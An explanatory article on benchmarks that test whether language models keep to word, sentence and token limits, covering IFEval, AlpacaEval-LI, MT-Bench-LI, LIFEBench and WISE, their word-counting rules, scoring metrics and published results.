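# Benchmarks of how well language models keep to word, sentence and token limits

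## How a length limit is stated, counted and scored

A length-instruction benchmark tests whether a language model keeps to a requested length. Each prompt asks for a text, for example a summary or an answer to a question, and sets a limit such as at most 100 words, exactly eight words or at least five sentences. A short program then counts what the model wrote. The program counts words the same way every time, whereas judging tone or insight takes readers, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. For that reason, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, included length limits among the 25 kinds of machine-checkable instruction in their benchmark, IFEval. Benchmarks with length as their main subject followed, with AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI in 2024, LIFEBench in 2025 and, in 2026, WISE, which tests how far a result depends on the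 wording of the limit. These benchmarks define a word differently and score misses differently, even though their scores look alike.

AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI put length limits in their prompts to reduce the effect of length bias, the tendency of judges to prefer longer answers. Developers usually compare models by showing a judge, either a person or another language model (an LLM judge), two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They also train models on such choices, and the models then learn to write longer answers. AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts that uses an LLM judge, tries to correct for length bias by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's choice partly from length and then removing the length term. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), which introduced the two benchmarks, shows that this correction can be gamed. Changing the length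 in one model's instructions moved its corrected win rate (the share of comparisons it wins) between 23% and 29%. The paper attributes the problem to the many prompts that have no right length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might call for three sentences on a phone and several pages on a laptop. Once the prompt adds "The answer should be 300 words or less", an answer padded beyond that length breaks an instruction. A judge may still favour the fuller of two answers that both fit, but the limit restricts how much a model can gain by padding.

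### Instructions and caps

A length instruction is part of the prompt, so the model reads it and has to plan for it. A cap is a setting that makes the software running the model stop the output after a fixed number of tokens (the units, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes), even mid-sentence. The model normally has no information about the cap.

Benchmarks state a length limit in the prompt and also cap the number of tokens the model can generate. In AlpacaEval-LI the prompt gives a maximum in words, while the software caps Llama 2 models at 2,048 tokens and Llama 3 models at 4,096. WISE asks for answers of 5 to 12 words under a cap of 120 tokens. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets the cap at 65,536 tokens, or at the model's own maximum if that is smaller. The cap should be high enough that it never affects the answer, as it is for short targets.

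LIFEBench's longest target is 8,192 words, but its list of models gives a maximum output of 8,192 tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several Qwen models. English prose takes more tokens than words, so these models would reach the cap before the target, however well they followed instructions. A low score for them at that length therefore reflects the output cap as well as any failure to follow the instruction.

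A reader can also make the opposite mistake and blame the cap for short answers that the model produced on its own. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced WISE, describes such a case. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged about three words whether the target was 8, 10 or 12. None of its saved answers used more than 9 tokens, so the 120-token cap had not cut them short. However, the researchers had not kept the raw responses and could not rule out that their own software had failed to extract the full text. They excluded both Gemini models they tested from their main comparisons.

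### Units and constraint types

Most benchmarks state limits in words, and the common alternatives are sentences and paragraphs. A program needs a convention for separating paragraphs before it can count them. IFEval's prompts specify either a Markdown divider of three asterisks or two line breaks, depending on the item.

LIFEBench measures English answers in words and Chinese answers in characters, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. It uses the same numbers for both, from 16 to 8,192. A thousand Chinese characters and a thousand English words are not the same amount of text, so the difference in units may explain part of any gap between a model's English and Chinese scores.

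Token limits are useful in practice because each token takes the model one generation step and uses memory. *Length Value Model* (2026) adapts LIFEBench to use token limits. But each model family divides text into tokens by its own rules, and the adapted benchmark applies the limit to each model's own count, so the same answer from two models can have different lengths. According to the paper, scores on the adapted benchmark are not directly comparable with the original ones.

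A limit also has a constraint type. An at-most limit allows any length up to and including the target, an at-least limit allows the target or anything longer, and an exact limit allows only the target length. A range allows any length between two bounds, as in IFEval's "write 450 to 500 words". The wording can shift a bound by one word, since "less than 487 words" rules out an answer of 487 words and "at most 487 words" allows it. The code of *MathIF* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems that reuses IFEval's checking functions, likewise treats "less than" as excluding the threshold and "at least" as including it.

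The type of limit greatly affects the difficulty. In WISE, six models answered the same 100 short questions under an exact target and under a range of 8 to 12 words. With the plainest wording, they met the exact target about 47% of the time and the range 89% of the time, averaged over the paper's figures for each model. An at-most limit can be easier still. One sample prompt in the IFEval paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink. The answer must include a name, a place and a year, and use fewer than 487 words. The sample answer is about a dozen words long. This example doesn't test control over length, because the model's default length (what it would have written without any limit) was already far below the maximum.

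### What counts as a word

*Words and Tokens*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing, opens the question with a sentence about a picnic. It has 16 words, or 18 if the comma and the full stop count too. Punctuation of that kind gives these benchmarks little trouble. Apostrophes and hyphens do. The phrase "Don't use well-known shortcuts" has four, five or six words, depending on the word counter, the rule or program that decides what one word is:

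| Word counter | How it divides the phrase | Words | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces and line breaks | Don't / use / well-known / shortcuts | 4 | WISE |
| NLTK's `word_tokenize`, without punctuation | Do / n't / use / well-known / shortcuts | 5 | AlpacaEval-LI, MT-Bench-LI |
| The pattern `\b[a-zA-Z0-9']+\b` | Don't / use / well / known / shortcuts | 5 | LIFEBench |
| The pattern `\w+` | Don / t / use / well / known / shortcuts | 6 | IFEval |

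If the prompt had asked for exactly four words, this answer would pass under WISE's rule and fail under the other three. The two counters that give five each split a different word. The tokenizer in NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit, a Python library for language processing) separates the "n't" from a contraction but leaves hyphenated words whole. LIFEBench's pattern splits the hyphenated word and leaves the contraction whole.

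LIFEBench counts "well-known" as two words because the pattern it uses to match English words has no hyphen. According to the paper's appendix, where the pattern is printed, the count includes hyphenated words and contractions, which a reader would take to mean one word each. The pattern also matches only unaccented letters, so a word like "café" adds nothing to the total. For Chinese text the program counts characters, and for mixed text it adds the number of Chinese characters to the number of English words.

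The IFEval paper does not describe its counter, so the evidence comes from code. Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* (2024), which automatically tests IFEval's counting functions, requires that "Hyphenated-word has two word counts." be counted as six words. The pattern `\w+`, which matches any unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores, gives that result. *MathIF* uses a copy of the functions that contains this pattern and carries Google's copyright notice.

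The counting rule can decide whether an answer passes an exact test. Asked for exactly five words on the chemical symbol for gold, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." Zhan and colleagues scored it as correct. IFEval's counter would find six words because it detaches the "s", and AlpacaEval-LI's would also find six, so the answer would fail an exact five-word test with either counter. Unless the prompt explains the counting rule, the model has no information about which one the benchmark will apply.

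In longer texts the difference is proportionally smaller, but it still decides whether some texts near the limit pass. An answer that has 100 words when split at spaces, three of them hyphenated, has 103 under `\w+` and so breaks a maximum of 100. Splitting more finely makes maximums harder to meet and minimums easier. Formatting can instead make the count at spaces higher than the `\w+` count. WISE counts the complete visible output, so it counts a heading marker or bullet that stands alone between spaces as a word, while `\w+` skips it.

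Sentence limits need a rule for where a sentence ends, and full stops are unreliable because they also appear in abbreviations. IFEval's sentence counter, as *MathIF* reproduces it, relies on Punkt, the standard sentence splitter in NLTK. *Source code for nltk.tokenize.punkt* describes a method that learns from unlabelled text which words are abbreviations, which tend to occur together and which tend to start sentences, then uses this to decide which full stops end a sentence. Google's tests for IFEval check the counter on strings of dummy text, such as one with five endings in a mix of full stops, exclamation marks and question marks. They do not cover bullet points without closing punctuation. Punkt splits text at punctuation, not line breaks, so it would treat such a list as a single sentence, where most readers would see several items.

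### From counts to scores

The simplest scores are the violation rate and the exact-match rate. The violation rate is the share of answers that break the stated limit. In AlpacaEval-LI, every limit is a maximum, so the violation rate is the share of answers that exceed it. The exact-match rate, the usual score for exact limits, is the share of answers whose length equals the target. Neither rate measures how far an answer is from the limit or target. If the maximum is 100 words, an answer of 101 words and an answer of 1,000 words each count as one violation.

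Mean absolute error is the average distance between an answer's actual length and its target, whether the answer is too long or too short. WISE reports it alongside the exact-match rate. With the instruction "Answer using exactly N words", eleven models hit the target 49.5% of the time, and their mean absolute error was 0.71 words. Exact matches add zero error to that average, so the other answers missed by about 1.4 words on average. The exact-match rate alone would not show whether they missed by one word or fifty.

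An absolute error means little without its unit and target, however. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) uses mean absolute error for limits in tokens, in words and in sentences, and an error of five is trivial in tokens and serious in sentences. The same holds for different targets in one unit. An answer 100 words too long is a gross failure if the prompt asked for 16 words and a rounding error if it asked for 8,192. Length deviation removes the problem by dividing by the target:

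length deviation = (output length − target length) ÷ target length

A positive value means the output is longer than the prompt asked for (an overshoot), and a negative value means it is shorter (an undershoot).

Positive and negative deviations can also cancel out when averaged. If a prompt asks for exactly 100 words and a model answers once with 150 words and once with 50, the deviations are +50% and −50%. Their average is 0%, the same as if both answers had hit the target. Without the signs, the average is 50%. The mean absolute error is 50 words and the exact-match rate is zero. Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an empty answer and one of 128 words, against a target of 64, also average to 0%. Their main results table therefore averages deviations without their signs. In any paper, an average deviation near zero is evidence of accuracy only if it was calculated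 this way.

Even without signs, the average deviation has two problems. First, an answer can fall short by at most 100%, when it is empty, but it can run over without limit. One 2,000-word reply to a request for 16 words has a deviation of 12,400%, which alone adds 124 percentage points to the average of a hundred answers. Second, deviation suits exact limits better than at-most or at-least limits. A 300-word answer to a request for at least 100 words meets the limit but has a deviation of 200%. LIFEBench's main metric, the Length Score, handles both problems by converting each deviation into a score from 0 to 100 that falls exponentially as the deviation grows, and by giving full marks to any answer that meets an at-most or at-least limit.

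No single metric has replaced the others. *LARFT* (2026), which introduces a way to train models to follow length instructions, reports Length Score and length deviation on LIFEBench, mean absolute error on a benchmark of short limits, and a different length score on a benchmark of long limits.

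## The length items in IFEval

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval to test instruction following in general. Length is one of its nine groups of instructions, and the others include keywords, letter case, punctuation and output format. Reports on new models often give an IFEval score, so many models have been tested on its length items but never on a benchmark devoted to length.

To write the 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request such as "write an essay". They used a language model to find combinations that made no sense, removed those, and had a model rephrase the rest. Then they checked and edited every prompt by hand. Because of the rephrasing, the wording of length limits varies between prompts, as in "less than 300 words" and "300+ word startup pitch".

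### Four kinds of length item

| Kind | Requirement | Example from the prompts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | A minimum or maximum number of words | An essay on Sunni and Shi'a Muslims of at least 1,200 words | 52 |
| Sentences | A minimum or maximum number of sentences | A story of at least 100 sentences | 52 |
| Paragraphs | An exact number, with a divider of three asterisks between them | An armchair advertisement in three paragraphs | 27 |
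| Paragraphs with a set first word | An exact number, with two line breaks between them, one of which opens with a given word | A two-paragraph story whose first paragraph starts with "realising" | 12 |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages that *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports for each kind. They add up to 143 length instructions. The overall percentages in the IFEval paper are consistent with a total of 834 instructions, so about one in six concerns length, and a model's overall score depends mostly on the others.

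Word targets include 20, 150, 164, 300, 400, 600, 800 and 1,200, and sentence targets include 4, 8, 20, 40, 60 and 100. Few prompts share a length, and each has a different task, so the items cannot measure how compliance changes as the target grows.

The paper's list of instructions gives "at least", "around" and "at most" as the relations for word and sentence limits. Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), which checks the scoring functions, covers only two relations for sentences, which work as "less than" and "at least". To score "at most 150" correctly with a "less than" check, the benchmark has to store the limit as 151. One prompt makes the boundary clear by asking for "less than 5 sentences (excluding 5)".

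In Google's tests, the paragraph checker still counts three paragraphs as three when an extra divider comes before the first or after the last. An answer fails if it has two dividers in a row with nothing between them.

### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval scores answers both strictly and loosely and reports each result at two levels, which gives four overall scores. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions that the model followed. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. If a prompt has three instructions and the model follows two, it gets credit for two of the three at the instruction level and no credit at the prompt level. Scores for a single category, such as length, are at the instruction level.

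Strict scoring checks the answer as the model wrote it. Loose scoring allows for additions that have little to do with the instruction, such as an opening "Sure, here it is:" or asterisks for bold type. It checks eight versions of the answer, which are the original and every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. An instruction counts as followed if any version follows it.

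This causes trouble for length limits. The scoring script from Google Research (2024) cuts the text at line breaks, and a paragraph of prose normally has no line break inside it. The "first line" can therefore be the entire first paragraph. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 300 words. Suppose a model writes 340 words, with 60 in the first paragraph and 50 in the last:

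| Version of the answer | Words | Fewer than 300? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | No |
| Without the first paragraph | 280 | Yes |
| Without the last paragraph | 290 | Yes |
| Without both | 230 | Yes |

This answer fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring, even though a reader would receive all 340 words. Removing asterisks doesn't change the count, because IFEval's word counter ignores them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

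Loose scoring can help an answer that exceeds a word maximum, because deleting lines may bring it under the limit, but it cannot bring a 280-word answer up to a minimum of 300. It can also help with paragraph counts. If a model writes four one-line paragraphs when the prompt asks for three, removing the first leaves three paragraphs and a stray divider, which the checker accepts.

When a prompt has two length limits, loose scoring can pass it even if no single version of the answer meets both, because the script looks for a passing version separately for each instruction. One prompt asks for at least 60 sentences but fewer than 600 words. An answer might have 62 sentences and 640 words, with 5 sentences and 50 words in each of its first and last paragraphs. The complete answer meets the sentence minimum but breaks the word maximum. Without its last paragraph, it has 57 sentences and 590 words,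 so it meets the word maximum but breaks the sentence minimum. None of the eight versions meets both limits, but loose scoring passes both instructions and therefore the entire prompt.

The strict score is therefore the one to use for length, but many published IFEval figures don't make clear which score they report. *EUREKA* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft Research report on twelve models, notes that model releases often average the different IFEval scores into one number.

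### Scores in 2023 and 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4 and the much smaller PaLM 2 S:

| Model | Prompt level, strict | Prompt level, loose | Instruction level, strict | Instruction level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |

These scores cover all 25 kinds of instruction. The paper charts the results for each category, but its table has no separate figure for length. Loose scoring added 13 prompts to GPT-4's total and 21 to PaLM 2 S's, but the table does not distinguish answers with a harmless introduction from over-long answers that passed because the scoring deleted a paragraph.

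In 2024, Balachandran and colleagues ran nine language models three times each on the same prompts and scored the answers strictly. The strongest models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, followed every instruction in 80% to 82% of prompts. Accuracy approached 100% on instructions about the language of the answer and about required content such as a postscript, and some models reached about 90% on punctuation and format. Models followed fewer than 80% of instructions in both the length and keyword categories.

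The gap is wider than it looks because passing a prompt means following all of its instructions, so a model that passes 80% of prompts follows more than 80% of instructions overall. These models were therefore clearly worse at following length instructions than at following instructions on average. Small differences between models within a category mean little, however. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave inconsistent results on 14% of a sample of IFEval prompts across three identical runs, and Balachandran and colleagues estimate that such variation can move a category score by 1 to 4 percentage points.

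### IFEval++ and the 2025 scores

By late 2025 the overall score had little room left to rise. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 95.9% of prompts under strict scoring. They suspected that a model could do well on the 541 published prompts and still fail on similar ones, so they built IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each prompt. Three rephrase it, three add an instruction that the program does not score, and three change the target or the task. For example, one original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words, and a variant asks for around 450 words. They gave GPT-5-mini the text of the scoring functions and used it to filter out variants that looked invalid.

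The researchers first had to repair IFEval, and their table of repairs lists 49 prompts, about 9% of the benchmark. For 29 of them, they only stated explicitly that an answer in all capitals or all lower case should be in English, an assumption already built into the checker. Other prompts were impossible to satisfy, such as those that told the model to repeat a passage containing commas and also to avoid commas. One repair explicitly concerned a length check. The prompt asked for at least five sections, but the paragraph checker accepted exactly five, so a model that wrote six would have followed the instruction and failed. The corrected prompt asks for exactly five. A few failures on the original benchmark were thus caused by errors in the benchmark, which matter more as scores approach 100%.

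Dong and colleagues also break down the results of six models by kind of instruction. They call the figures below accuracy. The percentages are consistent with an average over all ten versions of each prompt, not the originals alone. For example, no score out of the 52 original word-count instructions rounds to 91.2%, but 474 out of 520 does. The last column pools the four kinds, weighted by the number of instructions.

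| Model | Words | Sentences | Paragraphs | Paragraphs with a set first word | All length items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 90.6% | 98.1% | 74.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2% | 87.3% | 98.1% | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 87.7% | 83.7% | 95.2% | 81.7% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 82.5% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
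| GPT-4.1 | 85.2% | 75.6% | 88.5% | 77.5% | 81.7% |

All six scores are above 80%, a level that length instructions fell short of in 2024, and this set of prompts includes harder variants. Length is no longer a weak category for GPT-5, which did worse on writing entirely in capitals (80.4%) than on any kind of length item. GPT-4.1 did worse on sentence limits than on any of the other 25 kinds of instruction except limits on how often a letter may appear. A model can therefore have a high overall score and still fail one in four items on a particular kind of length limit.

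Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show that the fourth kind measures something besides length. The model produced the right number of paragraphs 98.1% of the time when it had to separate them with asterisks, so it could evidently count paragraphs, but it passed only 74.2% of the items that also specified a first word. The failures may come from the first word, or from the switch to two line breaks as the separator, which would make a heading on its own line count as a paragraph.

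#### Passing all ten versions

The main measure in IFEval++, reliable@10, is stricter. It credits a model for a prompt only if the model passes the original and all nine variants. Under this measure, GPT-5's score on the whole benchmark falls from 95.9% to 78.4%. For word limits alone, GPT-5 passed all ten versions in 88% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 80%, Llama 3.3 70B in 70%, Kimi K2 in 54%, GPT-4.1 in 48% and Qwen3-32B in 40%. For sentence limits, scores ranged from 84.8% for GPT-5 to 37.0% for Qwen3-32B.

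Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a prompt. A model that passes each version 96% of the time, with failures falling at random, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5's 88% is well above that, which means its failures cluster in a few difficult prompts. Qwen3-32B's failures also cluster, since random failures would give it about 16% instead of 40%. A low reliable@10 score is a problem for a user who needs every answer to comply, but by itself it is weak evidence that small changes of phrasing cause the model to fail.

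A separate experiment gives a better comparison. The researchers gave models each original prompt ten times, with random sampling. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of prompts in a single run, 85.6% in all ten repetitions, and 71.0% in all ten versions. Changing the prompt therefore lowers the pass rate more than repeating it does, but some versions are harder because they change the target or add an instruction. WISE isolates the effect of wording by varying only the wording.

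#### Changing only the number

Dong and colleagues ran one experiment entirely on word limits. They turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates and filled in every multiple of 10 from 50 to 800 words as a minimum, a maximum and an approximate target. This gave 10,944 prompts, which they tested on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Pass rates rose and fell as the number changed, and approximate targets ("around") were the hardest to meet. Even a change from at most 600 words to at most 610 could make many prompts fail.

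To produce that last result, the model must have written a different, longer answer when the number changed, since any answer that fits within 600 words also fits within 610. But each pass rate rests on only 48 prompts. At a true rate of 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so some of the movement between neighbouring targets is probably noise. The experiment is good evidence that the result for one prompt at one target is a poor predictor of the result at the next, but much weaker evidence that some particular numbers are hard.

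### What a pass leaves open

A model might well reach many of IFEval's minimum lengths without being told to. A blog post about sleeping well must have at least 400 words, and a one-week travel itinerary at least 164. A model that ignored both limits could easily pass, especially if its training had rewarded long answers. To find out whether the limits affected the length, a tester would have to run the same requests without them and compare the results, which IFEval's scoring does not do.

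The published category scores also mix minimums with maximums. Google's script prints one figure for all word limits and one for all sentence limits. A model that scores 85% on word limits may have failed the rest by exceeding maximums, falling short of minimums, or both, and by any margin. IFEval scores therefore cannot be used to test the claim that models write too much when the target is short and too little when it is long.

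Other demands in a prompt can make a length limit harder to meet. One prompt requires a blog post of fewer than five sentences and at least 250 words, so the sentences must average more than 60 words. The prompt that combines 60 sentences with a maximum of 600 words requires sentences that average at most ten words. Another requires the answer to a riddle in fewer than 20 words, including a title. Failing any of these limits counts against the model's length score, even though the difficulty comes from meeting two demands at once.

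### Descendants of IFEval

Several later benchmarks reuse IFEval's approach, and Dong and colleagues describe some of them in a survey of 36 instruction-following benchmarks. Multi-IF (2024) translates IFEval prompts and extends them into 4,501 multi-turn conversations. MaXIFE (2025) has 18,285 entries in 23 languages, each pairing a basic question with one to three instructions. In Chinese text, IFEval's counter would count everything between two punctuation marks as a single word, so a multilingual version needs a different counter or, like LIFEBench, a different unit.

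IFBench (2025) also uses checkable English-style instructions, but its 300 prompts cover 58 new kinds. It tests whether models that do well on IFEval's 25 kinds can also follow kinds they have not been trained on. A high IFEval score with a low IFBench score therefore suggests that a model generalises poorly to new kinds of instruction, and does not mean that it has become worse at IFEval's word and sentence limits.

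## AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI: maximum word limits added to chat prompts

AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI (LI stands for "length-instructed") add a maximum number of words to ordinary chat prompts and score both whether the answer keeps to the maximum and how good it is. Unlike IFEval, they let researchers compare answers with and without the limit. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced both benchmarks in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, released in June 2024 and published in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2025.

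### How the limits are set

Every prompt begins with "Answer the following instruction using N words or less", with a number in place of N, followed by the original request. To choose the number, Yuan and colleagues gave the request without any limit to three strong models of the time: GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 version), Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. They used the length of the shortest answer as the limit and compared each tested model's response head-to-head with that answer.

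Suppose the three models answer a request in 212, 180 and 245 words. The limit is then 180 words, and the 180-word answer is the opponent. If a tested model writes 181 words, it loses automatically. If it writes 60 words, an LLM judge (GPT-4) compares its answer with the 180-word one. The judge sees only the original request, without the limit, so it cannot take into account that the user asked for something short.

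Every limit set this way is achievable, because a strong model has already answered the request in that many words. The opponent's answer is always exactly as long as the limit, so an answer that keeps to the limit can't be longer than the opponent's. A judge biased towards longer answers will therefore tend to favour the opponent.

AlpacaEval-LI has 802 prompts, because three of the 805 in AlpacaEval 2 already stated a length. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. For MT-Bench-LI, Yuan and colleagues used only the first turn of each question and sampled three limits per question, which gives 240 prompts. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, instead describe the three limits as the answer lengths of the three models. If they are right, many of the limits are looser than the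 shortest-answer rule would make them. They also found that limits often repeated within a question, and removing the duplicates left only 175 prompts.

The word counter is supposed to skip punctuation, but it counts each double quotation mark as a word. NLTK converts the mark into a two-character token, and the counter skips only single-character punctuation marks. An answer of 179 words with one quoted phrase therefore counts as 181 and breaks a limit of 180.

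### Violations and wins in 2024

The table shows results on AlpacaEval-LI for eight chat models. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers that kept to the limit, to separate the quality of those answers from the automatic losses.

| Model | Over the limit, limit not stated | Over the limit, limit stated | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
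| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 91.1% | 46.1% | 29.9% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 84.8% | 28.2% | 11.3% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

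*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does not state which limits it used for the figures without a length instruction, but the figures are consistent with the benchmark's own limits. Each prompt's limit is the length of the shortest of three models' answers, so normally only one of those models keeps to it, or more if there is a tie. The models' shares of prompts answered within the limit should therefore add up to slightly more than 100%. They add up to 101.4% (8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, 42.2% for Claude 3 Opus and 50.3% for Mistral Large).

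The instruction affected every model. The November version of GPT-4 Turbo went from an average of 324 words to 182, and its violation rate halved. Llama 3 8B went from 303 words to 145 and almost stopped breaking limits. On the same prompts with limits, both Llama 3 models averaged about 150 words, while the three GPT-4 models averaged 180 to 187. The Llama 3 models broke fewer limits at least partly because they wrote less.

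Mistral Large wrote the opposing response for about half of the prompts, and Claude 3 Opus wrote it for most of the rest. GPT-4 Turbo, the usual opponent in AlpacaEval 2 and the strongest of the three on that benchmark, wrote it for fewer than one in ten. A win on AlpacaEval-LI is therefore usually over a somewhat weaker model than in the original benchmark.

A violation is an automatic loss, so a model's win rate cannot exceed its share of answers within the limit. For the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, that share was 50.7%. It won 29.2% of all comparisons, or 58% of those in which it kept to the limit. Llama 3 8B kept to the limit far more often, but it won only 24% of the comparisons in which it did so. Llama 3 70B had the best overall win rate because it kept to most limits and also wrote fairly good answers. The last column is only a rough guide to quality, because each model kept to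 the limit on a different set of prompts.

On MT-Bench-LI, the GPT-4 models and Claude 3 Opus had similar violation rates, between 38% and 45%. Both Llama 3 models had violation rates of about 20%, higher than on AlpacaEval-LI. MT-Bench-LI has only 80 different questions, so its figures are less precise than those from AlpacaEval-LI.

#### How far over the limit

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran both benchmarks in *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* and also measured the average number of words over the limit, counting answers within the limit as zero.

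Their violation rates mostly agree with the original ones. Llama 3 8B broke 7.8% of the limits on AlpacaEval-LI and 21.2% on MT-Bench-LI. GPT-4 broke 45.3% on MT-Bench-LI but 62.8% on AlpacaEval-LI, more than any GPT-4 model in the original tests. On AlpacaEval-LI, GPT-4 exceeded the limit by an average of 21.4 words across all answers, or about 34 words per answer that broke it, compared with about 19 for Llama 3 8B. Most limits lie between 50 and 300 words, so GPT-4 typically overran by a moderate amount rather than writing a full-length answer as if there were no limit.

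Gu and colleagues also showed that GPT-4 could correct most of these overruns when given an accurate word count, which it otherwise lacked. After each answer that was too long, their program told the model how many words it had written and how many to delete. With up to 15 attempts, GPT-4 kept to 99.2% of the limits on AlpacaEval-LI, up from 37.2%. In a separate test with one candidate at a time and at most 15 extra attempts, GPT-4 met 98.2% of the limits with this feedback after an average of 0.4 revisions, while sampling new answers reached 77.3% after an average of 2.5.

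The revisions raised GPT-4's win rate from 30.2% to 92.0%. Most of the gain comes from removing automatic losses, because GPT-4 had already won about 81% of the comparisons in which it kept to the limit. The win rates in this rerun are not comparable with the original ones. Llama 3 8B won 76.5% in the rerun and 22.5% in the original. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that the rerun used a different opponent or judge.

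### Limits cut to a tenth

Yuan and colleagues made AlpacaEval-LI harder by multiplying every limit by a factor between 0.9 and 0.1. With a factor of 0.1, a limit of 180 words becomes 18, and nearly all limits are below 50.

The researchers ran this test mainly on three models that they had trained from the base version of Llama 2 70B, which has had no training to follow instructions. They trained all three with forms of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In DPO, developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark which one people preferred, and adjust the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. The first model was trained with standard DPO, and the second with R-DPO, which adds a penalty for length. The third was trained with Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT-DPO), in which the researchers added length instructions to the training pairs.

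The standard DPO model's violation rate rose to almost 100% as the limits shrank to a tenth of their original size. It started below 50% according to the paper's text, but the results table gives 65.8% at the original limits. R-DPO's rate rose similarly from 45.0%, while LIFT-DPO's stayed below 10% throughout. On MT-Bench-LI, standard DPO and R-DPO both exceeded 80% once the limits fell below six tenths of their original size, and LIFT-DPO stayed below 20%.

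If a model's answer length did not depend on the stated limit, its curve would look like the one for standard DPO, because more of its answers would exceed the limits as they were lowered. R-DPO produces shorter answers in general, averaging 178 words compared with 216. This helps at the original limits but does not enable the model to adjust to a much smaller one.

This test supports the claim that models write too much when the target is short. The researchers found a similar pattern for standard DPO and LIFT-DPO when they repeated the test on AlpacaEval-LI with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which, unlike a base model, had already been trained to follow instructions. But the Llama 2 base model could keep to short limits after LIFT-DPO, so the problem is not inherent in them. Some other models shorten their answers a great deal when given a short limit, but still not enough. In *Can MLLMs Critique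 Like Humans?* (2026), models that write critiques of images produced 240 to 397 words on average when the prompt stated no length. When it asked for 30 to 60 words, the averages ranged from 48 to 118, nearly twice the maximum, depending on the model. These averages understate the overshoot, because a 200-token cap cut some critiques off in mid-sentence.

### Training on length instructions

Ordinary preference data does little to train a model to obey length limits. Yuan and colleagues started with 3,200 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. In 1,894 of the pairs, people had preferred the longer answer, and the prompts rarely mention length. A model trained on this data can therefore learn to favor longer answers regardless of the request.

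Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, tested whether reward models, which score answers as a substitute for human preferences, take stated length limits into account. They trained several on OpenAssistant data and then had them score pairs in which both answers suited the request but only one met the length limit. That answer scored higher about half of the time, no better than chance, while scores rose steadily with the length of the answer. When the researchers replaced the prompt with an empty one, the same answer still scored higher in more than 85% of cases.

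LIFT turns each ordinary pair into two new ones with a length limit in the prompt. Suppose people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word answer:

- With a limit of 210 words, both answers fit, so the 200-word answer remains the preferred one. (The limit is always ten words more than the longer answer.)
- With a limit drawn at random from between 120 and 200 words, such as 150, the 200-word answer breaks the limit. The 120-word answer becomes the preferred one.

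If people originally preferred the shorter answer, it stays preferred under both limits. The method drops the 223 pairs in which the answers' lengths differ by fewer than ten words, leaving 2,977. Two new versions of each make 5,954 training pairs, and the model trains on these together with the original 3,200. By these rules, the preference should switch in 1,894 of the new pairs. The paper gives 1,083, which is the number of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so either that count or the description of the method is wrong.

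LIFT-DPO greatly reduced violations wherever there was much room to improve. The table compares it with standard DPO on AlpacaEval-LI, and the last column again leaves out the automatic losses.

| Starting model | Violation rate | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 13% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 12% → 12% |
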